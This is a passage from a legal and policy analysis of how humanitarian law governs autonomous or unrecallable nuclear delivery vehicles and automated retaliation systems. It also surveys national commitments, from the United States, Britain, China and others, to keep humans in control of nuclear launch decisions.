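Lawyers disagree about which of the precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I apply to nuclear attacks. Some think only the general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians applies, while others would apply most of the article's precautions. NATO members could also argue that the detailed duties were new in 1977 and therefore, under these states' statements on nuclear weapons, do not apply to such weapons.

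In *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg take an intermediate position. They regard constant care as customary law that binds every state, and they apply the detailed duties wherever an attacker could not take constant care without fulfilling them. On that reading, most of those duties also bind the United States, which has not ratified Additional Protocol I.

The duty of constant care applies to everyone in a nuclear operation, according to their role. A submarine commander who fires at a set of coordinates may not know what is there. He can rely on the planners unless he knows something that makes the order look wrong, and responsibility rests with the authority that ordered the attack. The planners and the leader would still do the legal checks if he fired a torpedo on a programmed course instead of a missile.

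The people who plan an attack must do everything practicable to verify that the target is lawful. This duty also applies to those who choose the aim point, yield, route and delivery vehicle. If they cannot determine from the available information whether the target is lawful, the attack cannot go ahead.

Attackers must also choose the means that does the least harm to civilians. The commentary gives the example of a military port that an air force could destroy just as reliably with several 2,000-pound laser-guided bombs. A nuclear attack on that port would be unlawful, even if it passed the proportionality test. However, an attacker does not have to choose a method that yields less military advantage. Russia could argue that it need not use a missile instead of a torpedo against the same port, because the missile might meet interceptors and the torpedo would not.

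An attacker must usually also give advance warning of a nuclear attack that endangers civilians, unless the warning would spoil the attack. The warning may be general, without a date or an exact target. Telling a port that a torpedo is on its way would give both the inhabitants and the warships time to leave.

### The duty to cancel, and how it ends

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it learns that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* gives the example of an attack on a nuclear site, planned on Monday for Wednesday. If displaced civilians settle along the site's fence on Tuesday, the attacker must at least pause and estimate the casualties again. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg treat the duty to cancel or suspend as absolute, even when compliance is impracticable.

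Yet they also conclude that it ends at launch if nobody can abort the weapon. They know of no rule that requires an abort mechanism, though they call such a mechanism highly desirable. Their example is an operator who sees a nuclear missile heading for the wrong coordinates and can do nothing about it. In *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) list matters that states should settle in their NC3 arrangements, including the ability to divert and disable a warhead until it detonates.

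This gives governments an odd incentive to leave out a recall link, because only a government that has fitted one must use it if the facts change after launch. The lawyers' partial answer is that a lack of continuous communication calls for "extreme" caution before anyone gives the order. The duty to choose the least harmful means may also rule out a weapon without a link if an equally effective weapon with one is available.

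The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further for weapons that select their own targets. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and since updated, describes the duty to cancel as a duty to do everything feasible. The ICRC would not let a designer use that qualification to escape the duty. It wants people to be able to monitor and deactivate such weapons and, where they cannot, the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

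The ICRC cites as a precedent a 1907 Hague convention that requires certain naval mines to become harmless once those who laid them lose control of them. It also forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. That wording would clearly cover a nuclear torpedo that lost its way and exploded somewhere else, at least for states bound by the rule.

A recall link would have no special legal protection from the enemy. Using enemy codes and sending false orders in an enemy commander's name are lawful ruses of war, according to *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*. An enemy that stole the cancellation code could therefore lawfully switch off an incoming torpedo, which is what military opponents of recall links have feared since the Cold War.

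### Warships, military aircraft and torpedoes

The launching craft must have the right to attack before any of these precautions matter. In a war between states, only warships and military aircraft have that right. The rule dates from the abolition of privateering in 1856 and keeps private and civilian vessels out of the fighting.

The usual definition of a military aircraft can include drones. The armed forces must operate the aircraft, it must carry their markings, and a member of the forces must command it. It must also be "controlled, manned or preprogrammed" by a disciplined crew, so nobody has to be on board. An uncrewed B-21 could qualify if it met the other conditions.

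The law of the sea defines a warship more strictly, as a ship "manned by a crew which is under regular military discipline". The opposing view to Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's is that, because of these words, a vessel without a crew is not a warship and may not attack anyone. They reply that a crew is not absolutely required if the vessel meets the definition's other conditions, such as being under a commissioned officer's control. Their reading serves the purpose of the rule, since a state is clearly responsible for such a vessel, but the literal reading follows the wording that states agreed to.

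The two lawyers consider it essential that a state publish its position before it sends nuclear-armed uncrewed vessels on patrol. Otherwise two navies could meet at sea and disagree about whether one of the vessels had the right to fight.

The two lawyers class a torpedo, like a missile, as a "means of warfare", which avoids the problem because it needs no crew, flag or officer of its own. This classification depends on the owner not normally recovering the torpedo. If Russia released a Poseidon to wait for months and could retrieve it, the torpedo would look more like an uncrewed vessel, and Russia would have to defend its status as a warship. If it waited on the seabed, Russia would also have to explain how this fitted with the treaty provisions, mentioned in the Lieber Institute article, against stationing nuclear weapons there.

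### A torpedo with 50 hours to go

Suppose a submarine releases a nuclear torpedo at an enemy naval base 8,000 kilometres away. The torpedo travels at 100 km/h, so it will take 80 hours to arrive. The fleet is in port at launch, and the planners have judged that the expected harm to civilians living nearby is not excessive. At hour 30, when the torpedo still has 5,000 kilometres to travel, the fleet leaves port.

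The base remains a military objective, because its docks, fuel and ammunition still serve the enemy's navy. But the attacker will gain much less from destroying it, while just as many civilians will die. If the planners' justification depended on sinking the ships, the attack is now disproportionate. The attacker would have to cancel it if there were a working link to the weapon. Because this weapon cannot be recalled, on Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's reading the duty to cancel ended at hour 0, and the attacker does not breach it by failing to cancel.

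That moves the legal question back to whether it was reasonable, at the time of release, to expect the fleet to be there 80 hours later. Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet has a 2 per cent chance of leaving each hour. A ballistic missile that takes half an hour has a 99 per cent chance of arriving while the fleet is still in port, compared with 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20 per cent, for the torpedo. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* holds that a nuclear attack in practice requires near certainty about the military advantage. By that standard, if only the ships could justify the attack, the release was already unlawful, even if the fleet happened to stay.

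If the attacker had good intelligence that the ships would be in dry dock for a month, the release might have been reasonable. If the ships then left unexpectedly, that would not make the release unlawful, because its legality depends on the information the attacker had at the time.

Now suppose the fleet stays but the two governments agree to a ceasefire at hour 30. The ceasefire does not turn the naval base into a civilian object, but destroying the base must still offer a definite military advantage, which is hard to identify once both sides have stopped fighting. The explosion would probably also violate the ceasefire, depending on its terms, and the attacker would struggle to describe it as self-defence under the UN Charter.

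The duty of constant care applies throughout the operation, even if the duty to cancel has lapsed. The attacker can no longer argue that a warning would spoil the attack, since it no longer wants the attack to succeed. It should tell the other side at once where the torpedo is going, when it will arrive and how to intercept it. Fifty hours is enough time to move many people away from a port. Revealing the route would give away military secrets, and IHL lets commanders consider military interests when deciding what is feasible, but only a very valuable secret would justify leaving a city unwarned during a ceasefire.

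Designers could also reduce the problem by programming a torpedo to rise near the surface late in its journey, check for a coded confirmation signal and disarm itself if none came. A navy might well reject this design for military reasons, since an enemy could save the base by jamming the signal, but IHL would not prevent the navy from adopting it.

### How other vehicles compare

A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, so it raises the same legal problem as the torpedo. But its planners have to predict conditions at the target only half an hour ahead, and in that time a fleet is unlikely to leave harbour and a new refugee camp is unlikely to form. A bomber leaves people the most time to respond to new information, provided that its radio works.

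| Weapon | Last chance to stop it | What people must foresee at that point | Who selects the object it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, no recall link | Launch | About 30 minutes | People, before launch |
| Bomber in radio contact, carrying bombs | Release of the bomb | The fall of the bomb | People, before or during the flight |
| Torpedo sent to a base, no recall link | Release | 80 hours | People, before release |
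| Torpedo that searches for ships, no recall link | Release | Up to 80 hours, and every ship it might strike | The torpedo, within limits that people set |

An uncrewed bomber belongs in the second row only while its operators can contact it. If it is programmed to continue an attack after losing contact, they lose their last chance to stop it when the link fails, possibly hours before it reaches the target.

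The torpedo that searches for ships adds a different problem, because nobody knows at release exactly what it will hit or where. For a weapon that searches for its own target, warships are much easier to attack lawfully than a truck that soldiers have borrowed for a day, because warships are military by nature and their status does not change from hour to hour. The ICRC also notes that a weapon built to recognise a type of military submarine is less likely to strike a merchant ship.

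With a nuclear warhead, though, recognising the ship is not enough. Scaling up from Hiroshima gives a 2-megaton air burst a blast radius of about 8 kilometres. A torpedo that correctly identified an aircraft carrier 5 kilometres from a coastal town would strike a lawful target but might also devastate the town. People would have to confine the search to an area of open sea and allow for fallout and passing merchant ships within it. A smaller, emptier area would make the attack easier to defend in law, but the carrier would be more likely to have left it.

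### Must a person decide on each attack?

According to SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, a central dispute in the UN talks on autonomous weapons is what type and degree of human involvement IHL requires. The ICRC and the United States each hold an influential position.

The ICRC argues that the rules on attacks depend on human judgement of the particular circumstances. Article 57, for example, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the ICRC's view, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because nobody can assess the attack after that. The user must therefore be satisfied at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon operates, allowing for foreseeable changes. If the weapon is too unpredictable for anyone to do this, using it is like firing without seeing the target.

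The United States holds that legal duties bind people and states, not machines. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which a weapon does not have to "make legal determinations" even if it controls whether it fires. A homing missile, for example, does not have to assess whether its target is a military objective. Commanders must use the weapon lawfully, and they may rely on its software if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful depends partly on how well the software is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is.

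Both positions leave the legal judgement to people, and neither requires a torpedo to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. They differ over how much the person must know about the eventual strike, and over whether IHL needs new treaty limits. The ICRC wants a treaty that would restrict these weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians, among other limits. These limits are proposals, although the ICRC derives them from existing law.

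The dispute hardly arises for a torpedo sent to a fixed base. The ICRC's definition covers only weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention, not those that merely navigate by themselves. In its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States similarly distinguishes autonomy that carries out a commander's intent to hit a specific target from autonomy that selects targets the commander did not know about at activation. A torpedo sent to a port carries out the commander's intent in this sense, whereas one sent to hunt for ships selects its own targets.

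Some critics reject the second kind altogether. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) summarises their view that autonomous weapons, by their technical character, cannot satisfy distinction, however carefully people use them. That argument is weak for warships in open sea, since armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships. It is stronger near a coast, where fishing boats, ferries and hospital ships share the water.

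The American position does not permit every machine either. The 2024 submission points out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little or no judgement. An officer who turned a launch key simply because a screen displayed the instruction would satisfy a rule about human control but might fail one about human judgement.

### What a weapon review could establish

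A weapon review is a state's legal check on a new weapon before it enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to the Protocol to carry one out. Other states have at least an implied duty to do so, according to Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021), in *Weapons Law as It Applies to Nuclear Weapons*, but too few states carry out reviews for a customary rule to have formed. A US paper for the UN talks, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), calls reviews a "best practice". US policy requires one before formal development of certain autonomous weapons and another before fielding.

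Reviewers of a long-range nuclear torpedo would need to know its intended targets and whether it can reach only those. They would examine its blast and fallout, including how far the contamination would spread, how long it would last and how it would affect people's health. They would also ask whether the torpedo causes suffering that serves no military purpose. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg want the review to identify the circumstances in which using the weapon would be unlawful.

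Other treaties can also matter, such as a 1976 convention that bans its parties from using environmental modification as a weapon against each other. The two lawyers think it arguably covers a nuclear explosion intended to cause a tsunami. North Korea says its Haeil drone would raise destructive waves against ports, so a reviewer would have to ask whether that stated purpose was itself illegal.

The review should cover more than the delivery vehicle. As the lawyers use the term, a nuclear means of warfare includes the external control systems that enable the weapon to work, and Article 36 also requires review of new methods of warfare. A computer that could order retaliation would seem to need review as either a means or a method, even if the missiles it used had passed their reviews decades earlier.

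To assess the vehicle's autonomy, reviewers would need evidence of what it does when its navigation fails, it meets an obstacle or it receives a corrupted message. If it can select targets, they would also need to know how often it errs when it encounters merchant ships, decoys and damaged vessels. The ICRC insists that the weapon's behaviour be predictable and explainable enough for a reviewer to judge. If machine learning later changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets, the state must review it again.

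To show with 95 per cent confidence that navigation fails on fewer than one voyage in 100, engineers would need about 300 voyages without a failure, or roughly 24,000 hours at sea if each lasts 80 hours. Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulations and tests of individual parts. The successful Poseidon test that Russia announced in October 2025 gives almost no indication of how often the torpedo would fail.

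Even perfect reliability would not settle whether a given attack was lawful. The United States notes that most targeting questions depend on the facts of a particular operation. Tests at sea cannot establish how many people will be living near a port during a war, which way the wind will blow or whether the fleet will still be there. A review can only set conditions, such as a maximum range or a minimum distance from cities, and somebody has to check on the day of the attack that they are met.

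### Who judges an automated retaliation?

With automated retaliation, there may be nobody left to make that check. Suppose a leader chooses the targets in January and switches the system on during a crisis in June. The sensors then detect nuclear explosions, and the computer launches the weapons. It can establish that explosions have occurred, but not whether refugees have gathered near a target or whether the enemy government has offered to surrender.

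In principle, the leader could assess the retaliation when switching the system on. The ICRC's paper is about weapons that select targets, not about launch computers, but its reasoning implies that the leader would have to foresee every attack the system might launch while it was on. The ICRC also holds that advance instructions are not a sufficient precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after they are given.

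The American due diligence tests are also hard to pass, because nobody can measure how the system would perform in a nuclear war, and a country with surviving submarines has an alternative. Urgency is the strongest argument for the system, but it applies mainly to a state that expects to lose its leaders and weapons within minutes.

The military advantage of striking a target may also have changed. An enemy missile silo is an obvious military objective before a war, but once the enemy has fired the missile, the silo is empty and a strike on it would endanger the people living downwind as much as before. A lawful retaliation would have to aim at forces that could still do damage. Identifying them requires fresh information, which a system designed to operate after communications are lost would probably lack.

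If officers have to approve the launch, as they probably do with Perimeter, at least a person judges the situation, though they would have little information in their bunker. A submarine commander with equally little information can rely on superiors who have considered the target. Perimeter's officers would be acting because they could not reach their own superiors, so their role would be closer to deciding on an attack than to carrying one out. If they could not establish that the targets were still lawful, the verification rule would prohibit the launch.

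### Could it be a lawful reprisal?

A defender of automated retaliation might argue that the enemy broke the law first. IHL recognises belligerent reprisals, in which a state responds to a violation with an act that would otherwise be unlawful. A state may use them only to make the enemy obey the law again, not for revenge or punishment.

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg list five conditions for a lawful reprisal: the state must inquire carefully into whether it is justified, try other means first, obtain authorisation at national level, keep the response proportionate to the violation and announce it publicly. A nuclear retaliation that is already lawful, for instance because it strikes only military forces far from civilians, does not need to be justified as a reprisal.

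An automated system would first have to detect a violation of IHL, which would be difficult because a nuclear explosion on national territory is not necessarily a violation. An enemy that hit a remote silo with a small warhead might have complied with IHL, and sensor readings of light, pressure and radiation cannot show whether it had. If the explosion was an accident on the state's own base, or the alarm was false, there would be no violation to respond to.

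A leader could authorise the system in advance and announce that it existed, but that would not amount to trying other means after a violation. Britain's declaration on Additional Protocol I reserves a right to take some reprisals, but only after the enemy has disregarded a formal warning and a decision has followed "at the highest level of government". The measures must end when the violations do. A computer that fires everything it has after its leaders are dead cannot meet any of these conditions, and nobody may be left to tell the enemy what it should do to stop the attack.

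Courts have been strict about these conditions even with ordinary rockets. The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a claim of reprisal by Milan Martić, a Serb leader who ordered the shelling of Zagreb in 1995, because the attack was not a last resort and he had given no formal warning. In an article on the case for the Lieber Institute's *Belligerent Reprisals Series* (2025), the lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen does not discuss nuclear reprisals, but he argues that a state can never use a weapon in reprisal if it has promised by treaty "never under any circumstances" to use it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons contains those words.

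Reprisals also may not target certain people, including the wounded, prisoners of war and medical staff. Additional Protocol I extends this protection to all civilians. It is disputed whether customary law does the same, and Britain, France and Germany made declarations that leave some room for reprisals. Even on the most permissive view, the wounded and medical staff remain protected, and a warhead that destroyed a city would also destroy the hospitals where many of them are.

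People could in principle meet the conditions for a limited nuclear reprisal, but a machine acting alone almost certainly could not, because most of the conditions require a judgement made after the enemy's violation.

### Who is responsible for an error

Suppose a faulty chip, like the one that failed in June 1980, caused an automated system to launch a missile at a city. A computer cannot commit a crime, but the United States holds that ordinary principles of responsibility apply to the people and the state behind it. The US position is also that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians.

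This seems right for a fault that nobody could have expected, but less convincing for one that engineers had predicted. If advisers told a president that the system had a 1 per cent chance of a false launch during a month-long crisis, switching it on would be a decision to accept that risk. The American paper concedes that the law gives no simple answer on how much care people owe civilians in such cases. It refers to the general practice of states and common professional standards, but there is hardly any practice on automated nuclear launch.

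A war crimes charge would face a further obstacle. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg write in *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* that an attack may well be a war crime if a reasonably well-informed person in the decision-maker's position could have expected excessive civilian harm. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires more: the accused must have launched the attack intentionally and known that the harm would be clearly excessive. A president who hoped the system would never fire could deny both the intent and the knowledge. An engineer who hid bad test results might face charges under national law instead.

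A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with their weapons, including autonomous ones, even if no one is convicted. But if a malfunction does not violate IHL, the state could deny having broken IHL. The victim state would probably turn to the UN Charter's ban on force, and the two sides would then argue about whether an accident counts as a use of force.

Automation would also remove people whom the law expects to object. Commanders who learn that a target is no longer lawful must tell their superiors. According to Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, pilots and submarine captains who know that their supreme commander is unstable or malicious must verify that an order is legal and refuse to carry it out if they cannot, though this would put them in a very difficult position. A launch computer that checked only the code would carry out the order without verifying its legality.

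### Separating autonomy from the warhead

To find out whether autonomy makes an attack unlawful, it helps to imagine the same attack with people in control until the end.

| Attack | With people in control until the end | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any warhead on a city, to kill its inhabitants | Unlawful | Nothing |
| Two-megaton warhead on a naval base beside a city | Very hard to justify | Nothing, if people chose the base |
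| Small warhead on a remote base that a fleet may leave | Possibly lawful, and people can cancel | Nothing if a recall link works; otherwise people must foresee the whole journey |
| Small warhead on warships in open sea | Possibly lawful | If the weapon selects the ships, people must limit where it searches and what it may strike |
| Retaliation against surviving enemy forces | Possibly lawful | If a computer orders it, nobody checks the targets at the time |

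Compliance with the duty to cancel, in the third row, depends on whether a state can communicate with the weapon after launch. An autonomous torpedo with a reliable link would allow its owner to comply, while a 1970s-design missile with almost no autonomy would not. A recall link would therefore do more than a ban on self-navigation to make a state's nuclear weapons easier to use lawfully.

The "possibly" in the table depends on the older dispute over whether any use of nuclear weapons can be lawful. In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg write that if Additional Protocol I's definition of an indiscriminate attack is customary law, every nuclear attack would be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. In that case, a recall link could not make an attack lawful, though it would still let a government stop one.

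## National rules on human control, and which cases they cover

International humanitarian law has no rule specifically for computers that launch nuclear weapons. Governments have made explicit promises to keep people in control of these weapons, mostly since 2022. Some promises are worded to cover only a leader's decision to use a nuclear weapon, while others also cover the warning before that decision and the launch after it.

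### The American rule on nuclear use

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the promise appears in a paragraph about unintended escalation. Chris McGuire, who had suggested such a promise in 2021, recalled that it got into the review almost because defence officials "had bigger fish to fry".

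The words "informing" and "executing" extend the American promise to the steps before and after the president's decision, such as an analyst's check on a warning and the work of a launch crew. A promise that covered only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons would be much narrower. A government could keep it by having the president personally approve the launch, even if software interpreted the satellite data, wrote the warning, ranked the options, checked the president's code and fired the missiles.

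Lowther and McGiffin argue that an automatic system would not take the decision away from the president, who would have chosen its responses in advance. Such a system might satisfy a rule that covered only the decision. But because the American wording includes "executing", a person would still have to act when the decision was carried out.

The promise also covers decisions to end nuclear use, so a person must be involved in carrying out an order to stop. It does not require the United States to build weapons that can receive such an order in flight.

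The sentence does not define "critical", so an official who wanted more automation could argue that a particular step was useful but not critical. The word cannot mean every necessary action, because satellites detect missiles and fuzes set off warheads without human approval. McGuire, an early advocate of the rule, wanted only to reserve the president's decision for a person, and the published wording covers more than that.

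The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, in its national report for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association quotes the report as promising to retain, in all cases, a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's ...". This wording drops the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". It could be read as broader, because it no longer excludes minor actions, or as narrower, because one person somewhere in each stage might be enough. The association treats it as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, which is probably what the administration intended. The association's list of commitments, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no posture review after the one from 2022.

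The U.S. Congress adopted a weaker version in section 1638 of the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the section makes it U.S. policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section names three ways AI could do so: by affecting how weapons function, by affecting how people validate messages from commanders, or by weakening the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions".

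Section 1638 covers only AI, unlike the posture review, so a launch computer that followed a few fixed rules might fall outside it. The section requires human action in carrying out the president's decision but not in informing it. It also specifically protects the checking of orders, so it would count against letting AI replace the officers who confirm that a launch message is genuine if this made the check less reliable.

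### The 2024 White House ban

In October 2024 the Biden White House turned the promise into an instruction to government agencies, in a framework on AI in national security that accompanied a presidential memorandum called NSM-25. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI with the aim of removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by an American army lawyer, quotes this ban as current policy.

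The ban has probably lapsed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework was issued to accompany NSM-25 and is the most obvious example of such guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the change calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption. That complaint was not about nuclear weapons, and the administration had repeated the nuclear promise to other governments only weeks earlier.

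The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct the system. A system with a human on the loop could meet that standard. The text also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which gives some support to the view that a machine cannot hold command authority.

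The memorandum ordered a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September 2026. Either could contain a new nuclear ban. If neither does, the US promise to other countries remains, but American agencies no longer have the instruction on how to keep it.

### The Pentagon's general standard

Directive 3000.09 sets the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in all kinds of weapons. The 25 January 2023 version replaced the 2012 original. The June memorandum ordered an update by 3 September 2026. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. There were no public reports of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

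The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" lets a warship's crew set its missile defences to fire automatically, but it might require someone to approve the exact target of a strike near a town. The nuclear rule instead requires a human in the loop in every case.

In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the congressional armed services committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the directive does not define its central phrase. The group adds that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

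The difference between nuclear and conventional policy may be growing. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the revised text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the doctrine includes a possible move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. A month after the revision, the administration told other governments that it would keep humans in the loop for nuclear weapons.

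The directive's categories also fit a nuclear launch system badly. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which strike only targets that an operator has selected. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, uses much the same categories and lists the "timing of when to fire" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do for itself.

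By that definition, a dead hand could count as only semi-autonomous, because officers would have selected its targets in peacetime and the machine would control only when to fire. Timing is a minor matter for a homing missile in a battle already under way, but for a nuclear arsenal it includes the decision to start or join a nuclear war. The directive would still require appropriate human judgement, and anything short of a human decision to launch seems hard to justify as appropriate. Unlike the nuclear rule, however, the directive leaves room to argue that less would be enough.

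### Bills in Congress

A bill now before Congress would write part of the nuclear rule into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023.

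The association describes the nuclear ban as categorical, but the draft treats other weapons more leniently. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would prohibit autonomous lethal force only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft takes that phrase about human judgement from the directive and adds that people must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system must keep records of how it selected its targets.

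Unlike section 1638, the draft covers autonomy as well as AI, so it would also apply to a simple rules-based launch computer. It covers the decision to launch but not the information behind that decision, which the posture review also covers. It also leaves out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which the association says Gillibrand had proposed.

Her bill would also require an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve in writing any AI that helps select nuclear targets or carry out a launch. The department would first have to test the system realistically, review its legality, record its known failures and write procedures for overriding it. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the department first used it.

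None of this is law. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking up its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the motion needed 60 votes. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* explains that Democrats blocked the bill in protest over the war with Iran, while the House narrowly passed its own version. So the dispute was not about nuclear launch. In mid-November the two chambers had still not agreed on a bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the legislation's future uncertain. If Congress does not finish by early January, the bill will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

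### The other nuclear-armed states

Britain published its promise in June 2022, four months before the American posture review. Its defence AI strategy says that, however Britain uses AI in its strategic systems, it will ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The strategy therefore allows for AI in those systems. The word "political" suggests that elected leaders, not just any human, should have control.

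In a joint paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in August 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. France referred to this promise in its report to the 2026 conference. The three governments therefore share the broad American wording. However, "control and involvement" may require more than a human in the loop, since a person can be involved in a process without controlling it.

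Russia's 2026 report to the conference says that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. The quotation comes from the Arms Control Association's machine translation, so its exact meaning is uncertain. The sentence does not specify which steps must involve people. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations on military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

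In 2024, China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control adds that final responsibility must rest with people, who must keep "all relevant weapons systems" under their control so that nothing happens without authorisation. Because the white paper covers weapons as well as decisions, it could apply to a vehicle after launch, but it does not specify which systems are relevant or what control involves.

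India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The phrase could cover decisions to raise alert levels or move weapons, as well as the decision to fire them.

In a submission to the United Nations, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It said it supported this principle and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. This falls just short of a direct promise about Pakistan's own weapons, but Pakistan also endorsed a 2024 summit text that uses the "informing and executing" formula, as did the United States, Britain and France.

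The Arms Control Association's list has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public commitment about how it would control them.

A North Korean law adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. It also provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" could mean that officers would carry out standing orders, or that a machine would fire. Either way, North Korea uses the prospect of automatic retaliation as a deterrent, while the other governments promise human control.

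### Which texts bind in law

Most of these texts are policies that a government can change by itself. A president can replace a posture review. Directive 3000.09 binds people in the Defense Department but not a president. Section 1638 is part of an enacted law, but its heading calls it a "sense of Congress", a form legislators use to express an opinion. It says what AI "should not" do and sets no penalty.

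The ban in the Senate draft would be stronger because a later president could not simply withdraw it, but it could still be difficult to enforce. War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has refused to follow some requirements in the previous year's defence act, or has disputed Congress's power to impose them. A court would also be unlikely to hear a case about a secret launch system before somebody used it.

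A state's public promise to other countries can bind it under international law, but only if the state intends to be bound and the promise is clear. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, a specific activity that other countries could observe. A promise of "human control" is much vaguer, and none of the governments quoted here has described its statement as legally binding.

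### Five cases

Five cases show how these promises differ. In the first, sensors and a computer launch the weapons, and nobody approves the launch at the time. In the second, a leader has authorised a duty crew in advance, and the crew decides whether to fire, as Perimeter's officers probably would. In the third, a leader orders a torpedo to attack a particular port. In the fourth, the leader orders it to find and attack warships. In the fifth, AI writes the warning assessment, and the leader reads it and decides.

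"Barred" means that a system would conflict with the wording of the text, not that a court could stop it. The entries are interpretations because the texts give no examples.

| Wording | Automatic launch | Crew with delegated authority | Ordered vehicle, fixed target | Ordered vehicle that selects its target | AI writes the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France: "informing and executing" | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed if a person takes part in the assessment |
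| US section 1638: "positive human actions" | Against policy if it uses AI | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Not directly addressed |
| US Directive 3000.09: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Very hard to justify | Allowed | Allowed | Possible after review | Not directly addressed |
| US Senate draft: "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
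| Britain: "human political control" | Barred | Allowed if political leaders gave the authority | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Russia: "decisive role" | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed if human judgement remains decisive |
| China, 2024: "the decision to use" | Barred, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| China, 2025: weapons "under human control" | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Doubtful | Allowed |
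| India: "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Barred, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
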